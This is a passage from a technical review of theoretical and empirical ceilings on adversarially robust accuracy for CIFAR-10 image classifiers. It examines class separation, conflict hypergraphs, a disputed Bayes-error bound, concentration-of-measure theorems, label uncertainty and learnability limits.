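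The budget needed to change the true label also varies between pictures. Addepalli and colleagues found that low-contrast pictures change class at smaller budgets than high-contrast ones, and Jacobsen and colleagues found that some pairs of digits are easier to confuse than others. A budget that preserves the label of a high-contrast picture of a truck can be large enough to change the label of a grey cat on a grey sofa. The 727 invalid pictures suggest that a budget of 8/255 can change some labels on CIFAR-10, although Addepalli and colleagues assumed that it preserves them all.

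In their experiments, raising the budget of ordinary adversarial training from 8/255 to 16/255, which is clearly too large, cut a network's clean accuracy from 81% to 65%. They attribute the drop to contradictory labels, such as "frog" for a picture that now looks partly like a deer. Their method lets the network's answer shift somewhat on such pictures. It raised AutoAttack accuracy at 8/255 from 56.2% to 58.0% for one WideResNet, but it also included other changes. In a smaller network, requiring fixed answers again lowered accuracy by only 0.8 points at 8/255 under a similar attack, so contradictory labels probably explain little of the present gap at the standard budget.

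Nobody seems to have run the MNIST experiment on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Tramèr and colleagues suggest using a robust network to generate the perturbations, since attacks on such networks can blend one CIFAR-10 class into another.

Networks can reach current CIFAR-10 scores without making invariance-based errors. On MNIST, the certified score was far higher than a network that agreed with people could reach, but the best CIFAR-10 networks score about 75%, well below the limit of about 93% implied by the 727 invalid images. If that count is right, a network with certified accuracy above 93% at 8/255 would have to give the original label to some images that no longer match it.

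## The best possible score computed from the data

The best-classifier limit, unlike a training limit, depends only on the pictures, their labels and the budget, so researchers can try to compute it without training a classifier. For the limit to be near 90% on CIFAR-10, many pictures would have to differ from a picture of another class by at most 16 steps on every pixel value, twice the budget of 8. Yang and colleagues measured the distances and found no such pairs.

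### How far apart the classes are

They compared every training picture with the training pictures of all other classes, then did the same for every test picture. In ℓ∞ distance, the closest pairs are 54 steps apart in the first comparison (the 0.212 given earlier) and 56 in the second. Even these distances are more than three times the largest distance at which the pictures' perturbation regions would overlap.

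They also repeated the measurement after giving the pictures random labels. The closest pairs with different labels were nearer to each other than with the real labels, so the gap between the classes is not just due to having few pictures in a very large space.

Yang and colleagues proved that such a gap is enough for a perfect robust classifier to exist. Suppose that pictures of different classes are always at least 2r apart. For each class i, the classifier computes

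score_i(x) = (distance from x to the nearest picture of class i) / r

and picks the class with the lowest score. An unaltered picture scores 0 for its own class and at least 2 for every other. A change smaller than r moves each score by less than 1, so the right class stays lowest. On CIFAR-10, an attacked picture is at most 8 steps from its original and at least 46 steps from any picture of another class.

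This classifier is a lookup table that has to store the pictures it will be tested on, and the proof gives no guarantee for new ones. To check whether a neural network could do the same job, Yang and colleagues trained a WideResNet with access to the test pictures. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 100% without an attack and 99.99% under ten-step PGD. A stronger attack might lower the second figure, but a network of ordinary design can evidently represent a classifier far more robust than any on the leaderboard.

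Two other datasets contain a few real conflicts. In SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, one picture appears twice, labelled once as a 1 and once as a 5. Without that pair and one very noisy picture, the closest two of its 73,257 training pictures with different labels are 24 steps apart, still more than 16. In a reduced version of ImageNet, three photographs appear with both a cat label and a dog label. Any classifier must get one copy of each duplicated picture wrong, but such cases are far too rare to cause a 10% error rate.

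The difficulty is doing well on unseen pictures. With ordinary adversarial training, Yang and colleagues' network reached about 93% accuracy under PGD on its training pictures and 44% on the test set. Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, raised a TRADES network's test accuracy under PGD from 48.6% to 52.3% and cut the gap between its training and test accuracy from 43 points to 26. Dropout did not help ordinary adversarial training. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also places the difficulty in learning robust classifiers that generalise, and stresses the amount of training data.

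Memorising training pictures accounts for less of the error of the 73.71% network, which was trained on each of its synthetic pictures less than twice on average.

### Conflicts between pictures

When perturbation regions do overlap, the lowest possible error depends on how they overlap. Dai and colleagues record the overlaps in a conflict hypergraph, a graph whose links can join more than two points. Each point is a picture, and a link joins pictures from different classes if a single altered picture lies within the budget of all of them. For example, a link joins a particular bird, deer and frog if an attacker can turn each of them into exactly the same picture.

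Let p(v) be the probability of picture v, and q(v) the probability that the classifier gives v's label under the attack that is worst for v. The highest robust accuracy is then the solution of a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem:

maximise the sum of p(v) × q(v) over all pictures

subject to q(v) ≥ 0 for every picture, and q(v) adding up to at most 1 within every linked group

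The second condition holds because the classifier gives the shared altered picture only one set of class probabilities, which add up to 1. Dai and colleagues proved that for every set of values that meets both conditions, there is a classifier that achieves it. The program therefore gives the exact optimum for the given pictures.

The simplest case in which pairs are not enough has three pictures, u, v and w, each from a different class and each with probability 1/3. Suppose that every two of the regions overlap, but no point lies in all three. The conditions are

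q(u) + q(v) ≤ 1, q(u) + q(w) ≤ 1, q(v) + q(w) ≤ 1

Adding them shows that the three values sum to at most 3/2, so the accuracy is at most 1/3 × 3/2 = 1/2. A classifier reaches this by choosing at random between the two possible classes wherever two regions overlap. If a point lies in all three regions, the condition becomes q(u) + q(v) + q(w) ≤ 1, and the best accuracy falls to 1/3. (Dai and colleagues' text calls these two values losses, but by their own program they are accuracies.)

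A classifier that always gives the same answer to the same picture does worse in the first case. To be right about u under every attack, it must answer "u" in both of u's overlaps, which makes it wrong about v and w. If the three pictures are all at an ℓ2 distance of 1 from one another, the budget decides which case applies:

| ℓ2 budget | What overlaps | Best accuracy with random choices | Best accuracy with fixed answers |
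|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.5 | nothing | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5 to 0.577 | each pair, but not all three | 50% | 33% |
| above 0.577 | all three | 33% | 33% |

The middle row cannot occur on the standard ℓ∞ test. Each ℓ∞ region is a box with sides parallel to the pixel axes, and if every pair of such boxes in a group overlaps, all the boxes in the group share a point.

### The optimum for CIFAR-10

Dai and colleagues ran the calculation for ℓ2 attacks on the CIFAR-10 training pictures. They first took 1,000 pictures each of aeroplanes, birds and ships. They also trained a WideResNet on the same task with TRADES. At a budget where the lowest possible error was still close to 0, the network's error on its training pictures was about 60%.

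Random guessing among three classes gives an error of 67%, so this network had learned very little. Dai and colleagues found that training at large budgets usually failed in this way. Larger networks helped only at a budget of 1, the smallest they tried in that comparison. At a budget of 3, they removed the pictures that even the best classifier could not always get right, in case these were disrupting training, but the error on the full set rose from 57% to 64%. The usual ℓ2 budget for CIFAR-10 is only 0.5, so the experiment is better evidence of a breakdown in training under strong attacks than of the error of today's leading networks.

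The full program was too large to solve for all ten classes. At a budget of 4, a version restricted to pairs took about three minutes, one that included groups of three took nearly three hours, and one with groups of four did not finish within a day. Leaving out the larger groups gives a lower bound on the smallest possible error. Dai and colleagues also computed an upper bound by showing that some classifier must achieve a certain error. At small budgets the two bounds nearly coincide, so pairs are enough in practice. At a budget of 3 they found about 3 million groups of three and 10 million groups of four, none of which changed the result.

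The computed optimal error is 0 at budgets of 1 and 2, while the best certified models had errors of about 60% and 80%. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap, because a model may be robust on images that lack a certificate, and because the optimum applies to the training images, which a classifier could memorize.

The zero at a budget of 2 also applies to the standard ℓ∞ test. A change of up to 8 steps per pixel value has an ℓ2 size of at most 1.74, so a classifier that withstands every change of ℓ2 size up to 2 also withstands all of these. Dai and colleagues' calculation therefore agrees with the distances Yang and colleagues measured.

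The pairs of classes that conflict first differ from the pairs that people find most alike. At a budget of 4, birds and deer had the highest computed error, and both also conflicted often with frogs. Deer had the smallest average ℓ2 distance to the nearest picture of another class, at 8.22, and trucks had the largest, at 10.91. Cats and dogs, which people and networks often confuse, were not among the worst pairs. Closeness in pixel values probably depends more on backgrounds and contrast than on the animals, so a computed optimum gives little information about which attacked pictures people will misread.

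### From a finite set to all possible pictures

These calculations apply only to the pictures in CIFAR-10, which is a sample from a much larger population of possible pictures. The classes could overlap in that population even if they don't overlap in the sample.

Suppose each input is one number, with class A spread evenly from −1 to 0 and class B from 0 to 1, and the perturbation budget is 0.1. The best classifier puts its boundary at 0. An attack can push the tenth of each class that lies within 0.1 of the boundary across it, so the classifier's robust accuracy is 90%. If we draw two points from each class at random and compute the optimum for those four points, then about 93% of the time no A point lies within 0.2 of a B point, and the computed optimum is 100%.

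More data brings the computed figure closer to the truth, usually from above. Dai and colleagues saw this on MNIST, where they calculated the lowest possible error for the digits 1, 4 and 7 on sets of different sizes:

| ℓ2 budget | Full training set | 1,000 training pictures per digit | Test set, about 1,000 per digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.45% | 0.20% | 0.25% |
| 2.5 | 2.60% | 1.93% | 1.49% |
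| 3 | 10.98% | 8.77% | 7.73% |
| 3.5 | 25.87% | 22.83% | 21.81% |

The full training set has roughly six times as many images as the smaller sets, and its lowest possible error is higher at every budget. On CIFAR-10 at the standard budget, the computed error is 0 with 50,000 training images. It could become positive with 50 million, but nobody can tell from the present data at what size that would happen or how large the error would be.

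Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements do not establish perfect robust accuracy for the population. They argue that any close pairs in the population must be rare, because none appeared between the test and training sets. This supports their expectation of high robust accuracy on these test sets. It is weaker evidence about the population, since a new picture could have many possible neighbours of another class even if none of them is among the 50,000 training pictures.

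The result is much firmer for the benchmark itself. A leaderboard score counts correct answers on 10,000 fixed pictures, and the network trained with access to them shows that almost all can be right at once. If new methods level off at 90%, overlap between the test pictures will not be the reason. The population could still impose a limit, because a method that learns from other pictures has to classify the test pictures without having seen them.

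### Zhang and Sun's bound of 67.49%

Finding a limit for the population requires estimating the whole distribution. Zhang and Sun (2024) did this for CIFAR-10 in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* and concluded that no classifier could exceed 67.49% robust accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255, a quarter of the standard budget. They used this limit to explain the slow progress of certified training, where the best result at that budget rose only from 53.89% in 2017 to 62.84% in 2023.

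Their starting point is that a robust classifier has to give a picture's label to everything in the surrounding perturbation region. They represent this by convolution, which spreads the probability of each picture evenly over its region:

q(x, k) = average of p(x′, k) over all x′ within ε of x

Here p is the original probability density of pictures with class k, and q is the blurred density. Blurring makes classes overlap more, and Zhang and Sun proved that it never reduces the Bayes error. With a budget of 0.15, the Bayes error rose from 8.54% to 9.24% on one artificial two-dimensional dataset and from 5.39% to 9.66% on another.

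The blurred Bayes error is not yet a limit on robust accuracy, because blurring corresponds to a random change and an attacker picks the worst one. In the example with classes spread from −1 to 0 and from 0 to 1, the Bayes error after blurring is 2.5%, whereas the attacker can force an error of 10%. Zhang and Sun therefore add a second step. They assign each point to its most likely class after the first blurring, then blur the result again. Points that more than one class now reaches form a boundary zone, K, in which they count every input as an error:

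ζ = (share of q inside K) + (share of q outside K that does not belong to the most likely class)

They call ζ the irreducible robustness error, and 1 − ζ is their upper bound on robust accuracy. In the example, K runs from −0.1 to 0.1 and contains 10% of the blurred probability, so the formula correctly gives an upper bound of 90%.

The method also gave a plausible bound on Moons, an artificial dataset whose distribution is known exactly. The bound was 85.72%, and a network with certified training reached 84.24%. On CIFAR-10, the paper's own certified network reached 60.12%, about 7 points below the bound for that dataset.

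### The clash with trained networks

The top network on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard scores 73.71% on AutoAttack at 8/255. Its robust accuracy at 2/255 should be at least as high, because a network that withstands every change of up to 8/255 also withstands every change of up to 2/255. A score of 73.71% is already 6 points above Zhang and Sun's bound. The 2023 network that scored 70.69% also exceeded the bound, before they published it.

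AutoAttack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, so the contradiction is not a strict proof. The computed ceiling could still be correct, but only if AutoAttack, which was allowed changes of up to 8 steps, missed a damaging change of 2 steps or less in at least 622 of the 10,000 test pictures. This is very unlikely for a network without features that hide its gradients.

A certified result above 67.49% would remove this doubt, because the bound applies to the robust accuracy of any classifier and so limits what any method could certify. Randomized smoothing usually certifies against ℓ2 changes, but it can provide such a result because a change of 2 steps on all 3,072 pixel values has an ℓ2 size of only 0.435. Salman, Li and colleagues reportedly certified about 68% at 2/255 with smoothed classifiers in 2019. That would be only about half a point above the bound, which is less than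 the margin of error of 0.9 points either way on 10,000 pictures, and certificates from smoothing hold only with high probability. The AutoAttack score is stronger evidence because it exceeds the bound by much more, at a much larger budget.

### Errors in the formula and the density estimate

Part of the problem is that the formula blurs the distribution and then looks for conflicts around the blurred inputs, which in effect lets the attacker move each picture twice. In the earlier example, with an A point at −0.2, a B point at +0.6 and a budget of 0.3, a classifier that switches at 0.2 has a robust accuracy of 100%. Blurring spreads A from −0.5 to 0.1 and B from 0.3 to 0.9, with no overlap. The search for conflicts then extends A up to 0.4 and B down to 0, so K runs from 0 to 0.4. One sixth of the blurred probability lies in that zone, so the formula gives an upper bound of 83%. The formula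 therefore does not give a valid upper bound for every distribution.

This flaw alone cannot explain the CIFAR-10 result. With a budget of 2 steps, two blurrings reach 4 steps from each picture, so they create a conflict only between pictures within 8 steps of each other. The closest training pictures of different classes are 54 steps apart, so the formula would give an error of 0 if applied directly to the training pictures and their labels. Almost all of the 32.5% must come from the way Zhang and Sun estimated the distribution between and around those pictures.

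The bound comes from kernel density estimation, which places a smooth hill of probability on every known picture and adds the hills together. The width of the hills, called the bandwidth, largely determines the result. The bound approaches 100% when the hills are very narrow, because the classes hardly overlap, and 10%, the result of guessing among ten classes, when they are so wide that the classes become almost indistinguishable. In one or two dimensions, a few thousand points show which width fits the data. But CIFAR-10 has only 5,000 training pictures per class in a space of 3,072 dimensions, so the data provide very little information about the density between the pictures.

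Neither of Zhang and Sun's papers on the subject gives the bandwidth for CIFAR-10. The first describes how to compute the convolution numerically on a grid of points. This is practical for two-dimensional data, but for CIFAR-10 a grid with only two points per pixel value would have 2^3072 points, a number with 925 digits. Zhang and Sun must have used a further approximation for the images, but they do not describe it.

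Zhang and Sun's follow-up, *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (2024), makes it possible to test the estimate. It considers a weaker kind of robustness, in which a classifier may change its answer on a small share κ of the perturbation region. They proved that when the best classifier for this goal meets the condition at some picture, it is fully robust there within a smaller ℓ∞ budget:

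smaller budget = ε × (1 − (2κ)^(1/n))

where n is the number of pixel values. They then used the earlier formula at the smaller budget as an upper bound on the weaker kind of robust accuracy. For CIFAR-10 they set κ to 10% and ε to 2 steps. With n = 3,072, the smaller budget is about 0.001 of a step. Pixel values in a stored picture are whole numbers, so this is practically the same as having no attacker.

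At that budget, the bound for CIFAR-10 is still only about 91%, 0.2 points above the best network tested. Ordinary classifiers already label 99.5% of the test pictures correctly, so the estimated bound is too low, and at least 8 points of the error it predicts do not come from attacks. If the estimated distribution is this inaccurate without an attacker, the further drop to 67.49% at 2/255 is not reliable either.

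### Uncertain labels and a stricter definition

Zhang and Sun anticipated the objection that real classes are well separated. They replied that taking or compressing a photograph loses information, so some uncertainty about the label always remains. As evidence, they cited the repeated labels that Peterson and colleagues collected, in which people disagreed to some extent about more than a third of the CIFAR-10 test pictures.

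This is a good argument against a Bayes error of exactly 0 for human labels, but it has less force for the benchmark, which compares each answer with one fixed label. If 45 of 51 people call a picture a cat and the others call it a dog, a randomly chosen person's label is uncertain, but the label in the test set is always "cat". Zhang and Sun estimate that the ordinary Bayes error of CIFAR-10 and FashionMNIST, a set of small clothing pictures, is between 3.1% and 5.2%. For CIFAR-10, even the lower figure is about six times the error of the best ordinary classifiers.

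They also define a stricter error, ζ♯, that depends much more heavily on uncertain labels. The classifier must give the original label throughout the perturbation region and also correctly label every real input that could occur there. If the original label is "cat" and a picture of a dog could occur within the region, no classifier can meet both requirements.

An input also fails if its own label is at all uncertain. A picture that is a cat with 99% probability adds 1% of its weight to the Bayes error but all of its weight to ζ♯. Zhang and Sun justify this by considering repeated draws of the same input. The chance that every label is "cat" after 500 draws is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%, and it approaches 0 with more draws.

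By this standard, if just one person in 51 disagreed about the label of each picture in a third of CIFAR-10, no classifier could score above about 67%, even with no perturbation. On Moons, where random noise gives almost every input a small chance of belonging to either class, the certified network's measured accuracy fell from 84.24% under the usual definition to less than 0.00001%. On CIFAR-10 it fell from 60.12% to 54.26%. It is reasonable to require that a robust answer also be correct, but when labels are uncertain, this definition mostly measures how many inputs have any doubt about their label.

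Zhang and Sun acknowledge that accuracy under the usual definition can exceed the limit set by the stricter one. This does not resolve the conflict, because they calculated the 67.49% figure with ζ, the version intended for the usual definition.

In the follow-up, Zhang and Sun list the difficulty of obtaining the true class probabilities as a limitation, but say density estimation or repeated labelling can make up for it. They also note, in the method's defence, that a classifier could exceed such a bound by overfitting the sample. However, the 73.71% comes from test pictures that the network did not train on. Years of choosing methods by their scores on the same 10,000 pictures may have inflated results a little, but that can't explain a 6-point excess at four times the budget. Zhang and Sun do not appear to have published a response to the AutoAttack results.

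## Impossibility theorems and their assumptions

Zhang and Sun's bound failed largely because a few thousand pictures per class reveal very little about a distribution in 3,072 dimensions. Other theorists avoid that problem by assuming a simple distribution, such as points spread evenly over a sphere, and proving a limit on how robust any classifier can be on it. These proofs hold for every network design, training method and amount of data, so they are the strongest argument that the difficulty lies in the problem. Their relevance to CIFAR-10 depends on how closely the distribution of its pictures resembles the assumed one.

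### Why a few errors are close to almost everything

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, studied a task with two classes of inputs. One class lies on a sphere of radius 1, and the other lies on a sphere of radius 1.3 with the same centre. Each input has n coordinates, and most of the experiments used n = 500.

Suppose a classifier mislabels 1% of the inner sphere, and call the mislabelled points E. An attacker who can move an input by up to ε along the sphere succeeds whenever the input starts within ε of E. The robust error is therefore the share of the sphere within ε of E, including E itself. The attacker never leaves the inner sphere, so the true class stays the same, and the original label and the oracle label give the same score.

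The classifier would be most robust if as few points as possible were near its errors. The best arrangement of errors is given by an isoperimetric inequality, a theorem about which shape of a given size grows least when extended in all directions. On a sphere, that shape is a round cap, which contains every point above a certain height in some direction. Any other set of errors of the same size puts at least as many points within the attacker's reach.

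It remains to work out how far the cap is from a typical point. The squares of the 500 coordinates add up to 1, so a typical coordinate is only about 1/√500, or 0.045. A single coordinate roughly follows a normal distribution with that standard deviation. A cap with 1% of the sphere begins 2.33 standard deviations above the equator, at a height of just 0.104. About 98% of the sphere lies within 0.104 of the equator, so nearly every point is within about 0.2 of the cap. In general,

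robust error ≥ Φ( Φ⁻¹(μ) + ε√n ), approximately

Here μ is the ordinary error, Φ(t) is the share of a normal distribution below t standard deviations, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. With μ = 1%, n = 500 and ε = 0.2, the sum in brackets is −2.33 + 4.47 = 2.14, which gives a robust error of 98%. Two random points on this sphere are about 1.41 apart, so a move of 0.2 is small. On a sphere in three dimensions, a cap covering 1% of the surface would cover only 4% after being extended by 0.2.

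Gilmer and colleagues stated their theorem in terms of the average distance to the nearest error, which can be at most about Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n. For n = 500, the two formulas give:

| Ordinary error | Largest possible average distance to an error | Lowest possible robust error at ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.10 | 98% |
| 0.01% | 0.17 | 77% |
| 1 in a million | 0.21 | 39% |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.25 | 13% |

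Errors that are a million times rarer are only about 2.4 times as far from typical points. The team trained 60 networks of three designs on this task, and their errors were about as far away as the theorem allows. Another network made no mistakes on 20 million random points, yet an attack found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from points on the inner sphere.

A distribution has concentration of measure if any set holding a non-negligible share of it is close to almost all of it. In *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018) proved that any classifier with some constant error is vulnerable on such a distribution. They expand the error region until it covers half the distribution, then expand that half until it covers nearly everything. The proof applies, for example, whenever the n components of an input are independent. An attacker then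 needs to change a number of components proportional to √n, which is about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image before constant factors. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) adds that an attacker can find such changes in polynomial time, so computational difficulty would not protect the classifier.

### A version that needs no initial errors

The theorems so far assume that the classifier makes some mistakes without an attacker. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, replaced that assumption with one about how widely each class is spread. They take a class that the classifier assigns to at most half of the sphere, as it must for all classes but one. The other labels then cover at least half, and by the isoperimetric inequality, the share of the sphere more than ε away from them is at most

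0.63 × exp( −(n − 1)ε²/2 )

For n = 500 and ε = 0.2, this is about 0.003%. If the density of the class is never more than V times the uniform density on the sphere, at most V × 0.003% of its inputs can be safe.

In this theorem, as in the benchmark, any answer other than the original label is an error. The theorem holds for every division of the sphere into classes, including the oracle's. When the bound is strong, small changes therefore move most inputs out of their true class, and even a classifier that always agreed with people would fail. If a strong bound applied to CIFAR-10, there would be many invalid adversarial images. Bartoldson and colleagues found them for about 7% of the test set, although an attack aimed at people might produce more.

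The bound becomes vacuous when the density V exceeds about 34,000, which is easy to reach in many dimensions. A class whose inputs all have positive values in 16 particular coordinates fills only 1/65,536 of the sphere, which is small enough to make the bound vacuous. Photographs of cats satisfy far more constraints than that, since neighbouring pixels usually have similar values.

Pictures also lie in a cube instead of on a sphere, because every pixel value is between 0 and 1. For pixel values spread evenly over the cube, Shafahi and colleagues' inequality gives

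robust error ≥ Φ( Φ⁻¹(μ) + 2.51 × ε )

for both the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms. The number of dimensions has dropped out. At the standard ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, an error region of 5% only has to grow to 5.9%.

A simple example shows that the guarantee is this weak. If pixel values are uniformly random between 0 and 1, a classifier that is wrong exactly when one particular pixel is below 0.05 has an ordinary error of 5%. An attacker can cause an error whenever that pixel is below 0.05 + 8/255, or 0.081, so the robust error is 8.1%. Concentration would therefore allow about 92% robust accuracy under the benchmark's main norm, even on uniformly random pixels.

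The limit is stronger for the ℓ2 test. At the usual budget of 0.5, a 5% error region must grow to at least 35%, which would cap robust accuracy at 65%. By Bunzel's count, networks on the public leaderboard average 76% on that test, so real pictures do not behave like evenly spread pixel values.

Shafahi and colleagues also checked whether the number of pixels alone matters. They enlarged MNIST digits by turning each pixel into a block of identical pixels, and proved that the fundamental limit stays the same if the ℓ2 budget grows in proportion to the image's width. An adversarially trained network for 56 × 56 digits (3,136 pixel values) was also far more robust than one for CIFAR-10 (3,072). They attribute part of the difference to a lower limit for CIFAR-10, whose classes are more varied and spread out. But they compared only trained networks, and poorer learning on more complicated images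 would produce the same difference.

When Gaussian noise is added to a real picture, the distribution of the noisy versions is known. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) applies the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality to a network's errors on these versions. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 for every pixel value, and the network mislabels 1% of the noisy versions. If we ignore the limits on pixel values, at least half of the noisy versions must lie within an ℓ2 distance of 0.23 of an error, which is less than half the usual budget. However, the noise itself has an ℓ2 size of about 5.5 on a CIFAR-10 picture. The result links a network's errors on noisy pictures to attacks on noisy pictures, and gives no limit for clean ones.

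### Measuring concentration on real pictures

If concentration limits robustness on CIFAR-10, every possible error region of a realistic size must grow a lot when extended by 8/255. Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, looked for regions that grow as little as possible. They found the pictures with the closest neighbours, grouped them into clusters and drew a high-dimensional box around each cluster. Everything outside the boxes became the error region. They then counted how many test pictures lay in that region before and after extending it, and compared the results with Mądry and colleagues' networks:

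| Dataset and ℓ∞ budget | Error region | After extension | Trained network, ordinary error | Trained network, robust error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 1.35% | 8.28% | 1.20% | 10.70% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 14.22% | 29.21% | 12.70% | 52.96% |

On CIFAR-10, the network had 24 percentage points more robust error than the region. A smaller region, containing 5.94% of the test images, grew to 18.13%, which would correspond to 82% robust accuracy. For ℓ2 changes of 0.49, the team found a region that grew only from 5.14% to 5.83%.

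These figures are lower bounds on the limit that concentration imposes, because a better search could find a region that grows less. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (Prescott, Zhang and Evans, 2021) searches over half-spaces, regions with a single flat boundary, which it proves are optimal for some normal distributions. On CIFAR-10, this raised the estimated limit at 8/255 from about 82% to above 93%. Most of the remaining error is the ordinary error that the method assumes at the start. The small gap on MNIST in the table may also reflect a poor search, so it is weak evidence that the digit network was close to a real limit.

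Gilmer and colleagues had already found considerable room for improvement in robustness to ℓ2 changes on MNIST. They constructed a half-space that contained 1% of the digits and lay at an average distance of 6.59 from the others. For an ordinary network with 0.7% error, the average distance to an error was only 1.3.

Another approach assumes that a smooth image generator produces the pictures from normally distributed random numbers. A small change in the numbers then makes only a small change in the picture, so concentration among the numbers carries over to the pictures. Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi used this idea in 2018 to estimate limits for CIFAR-10 and SVHN. Prescott and colleagues point out that such limits hold for the generator's pictures, which may differ from real ones.

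### Adding uncertain labels

Concentration depends only on how the inputs are distributed, so shuffling all the labels would not change the limit it gives. Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, argued that this makes the limit unrealistically high. For two normally distributed classes, they proved that the error region that grows least lies at the edge of one class farthest from the other. A classifier with that error region would get some of the easiest inputs wrong and all the difficult ones right, which no normal training method would produce.

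They therefore considered only regions where people tend to disagree with the assigned label. Using the repeated human labels that Peterson and colleagues collected, they defined

label uncertainty = 1 − (share choosing the assigned label) + (largest share choosing another label)

If 45 of 51 people call a picture a cat and the other 6 call it a dog, the picture's uncertainty is 1 − 0.88 + 0.12 = 0.24 if its assigned label is "cat" and 1.76 if it is "dog". The average uncertainty was between 0.17 and 0.23 for the pictures that leading robust networks got wrong, and less than 0.1 for the whole test set. Zhang and Evans required an average of at least 0.17 in the error region.

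For classifiers with an ordinary error of at least 8%, the estimated limit on robust accuracy at a perturbation size of 8/255 was about 82% with this requirement and 90% when labels were ignored. The best network at the time scored 66%. The paper concluded that images with uncertain labels may explain the vulnerability of trained networks better than concentration does.

The 82% figure is a weaker ceiling than it appears. It applies only to classifiers with at least 8% ordinary error, and Bartoldson and colleagues' best network is already below that, at 6.3%. Both the 82% and 90% figures could also be too low, because a search that misses the best region underestimates the limit, although Zhang and Evans describe them as upper bounds on robustness. The search with labels used combinations of boxes, while the 90% came from half-spaces. Switching from boxes to half-spaces had earlier raised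 an estimate by 11 points without labels, so the gap between the two figures may partly come from the change in shape. The label requirement did lower the estimate when both searches used boxes, so it has some effect, though its size is unclear.

A further test suggests that the most uncertain pictures account for only a small part of the error. Zhang and Evans let a robust network skip the 2% of test pictures with the highest uncertainty. Its robust accuracy rose from 59.5% to 60.4%, close to the 60.7% it would have reached if it had failed on all the skipped pictures. It still failed on nearly 40% of the remaining pictures.

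### What happens when ordinary error disappears

Shafahi and colleagues' theorems and Fawzi and colleagues' generator-based result apply even to perfect classifiers, because neither uses the oracle label to score predictions. The theorems that assume some ordinary error do use the oracle label, and they put no limit on a perfect classifier, because an attacker has no error to move towards if the classifier is right about every possible input. On the two spheres, a rule that compares an input's distance from the centre with 1.15 is always correct and withstands any change smaller than 0.15. According to Dai and colleagues' calculation, the best possible classifier on the finite CIFAR-10 set also has almost no robust error at the standard budget.

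If concentration around ordinary errors caused the plateau, robust accuracy should improve mainly when ordinary error falls. CIFAR-10 networks do not follow that pattern. The best ordinary classifiers have an error rate of only 0.5%, yet networks with ordinary training have almost no robustness. The network with 73.71% robust accuracy makes about 12 times as many ordinary errors as the best classifiers. Gilmer and colleagues similarly observed that adversarial training had improved robustness without reducing test error. If a network can become more robust without making fewer ordinary errors, it has not reached the limit that concentration sets for its error rate.

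### Robust classifiers that are hard to learn

Practical training can fail to find a robust classifier even when one exists. On the two spheres problem, Gilmer and colleagues trained a simple network whose boundary between the classes is an ellipsoid with 500 adjustable shape values. The network is perfect if every value is between 0.59 and 1. Training on 50 million points produced a perfect network. With 1 million points, 325 of the 500 values were outside the range, although the estimated ordinary error was around 10⁻²⁰. On a random input, the values that were too high and too low cancelled out, but an attacker could move the input towards the coordinates with wrong values.

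In another run, the team started the network at a perfect solution. After 1,000 steps of ordinary training, an attack could find errors again because of the training objective, even though the average loss had fallen. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a different method that gives a near-perfect robust classifier for the spheres, even though standard networks become very hard to train robustly on them as the dimension grows.

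Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved that robust classification can require much more training data than ordinary classification. In their main example, each class is a cloud of points around its own centre in d dimensions. A single training example can be enough for accurate ordinary classification, because small mistakes in the estimated centre mostly cancel out over many coordinates. An ℓ∞ attacker can exploit all those mistakes at once, so the number of examples needed for robust classification grows roughly in proportion to ε²√d. For 3,072 dimensions, √d is about 55.

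Under this result, error should fall slowly as the data grow, with no permanent floor. In Bartoldson and colleagues' formula, a shortage of data would affect the term that shrinks with the number of pictures, not the constant that sets the plateau. A plateau could still appear if synthetic pictures stopped providing new information, but that would be a limit of the generator.

*A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (Bubeck and Sellke, 2021) proves a similar result for network size. A network needs about n × d parameters to fit n noisy examples in d dimensions smoothly, so that its output never changes sharply between nearby inputs. Without the smoothness requirement, about n parameters can be enough. For the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training pictures, n × d is 154 million, less than the 366 million parameters of the 73.71% network. For that network's 300 million synthetic pictures, n × d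 is about 920 billion.

The second number is probably larger than the network needs. Pictures vary in far fewer than 3,072 independent ways. The theorem also concerns networks that fit the noise in their training labels, and this network had little chance to memorise that noise. A network can also be robust on most pictures without being smooth everywhere. Like the result on data, the theorem predicts that larger networks will keep improving.

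Only computational difficulty would produce what looks like a permanent plateau well below the best-classifier limit. In *Adversarial Examples from Computational Constraints*, Bubeck, Lee and colleagues (2019) constructed a task for which a robust classifier exists and a moderate number of examples is enough to identify it. Learning an ordinary classifier for this task is easy, but learning a robust one takes an infeasible amount of computation for any algorithm in a broad class that learns from averages over the data. More data, larger networks and better designs would not overcome this if training still relied on such an algorithm.

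The task is artificial, and the theorem gives no reason to think that CIFAR-10 is similar. People correctly labelled about 64% of the attacked pictures that the best network got wrong. This is some evidence that CIFAR-10 is different, because it means there is at least one feasible way to learn to recognise them.

### Theory about networks themselves

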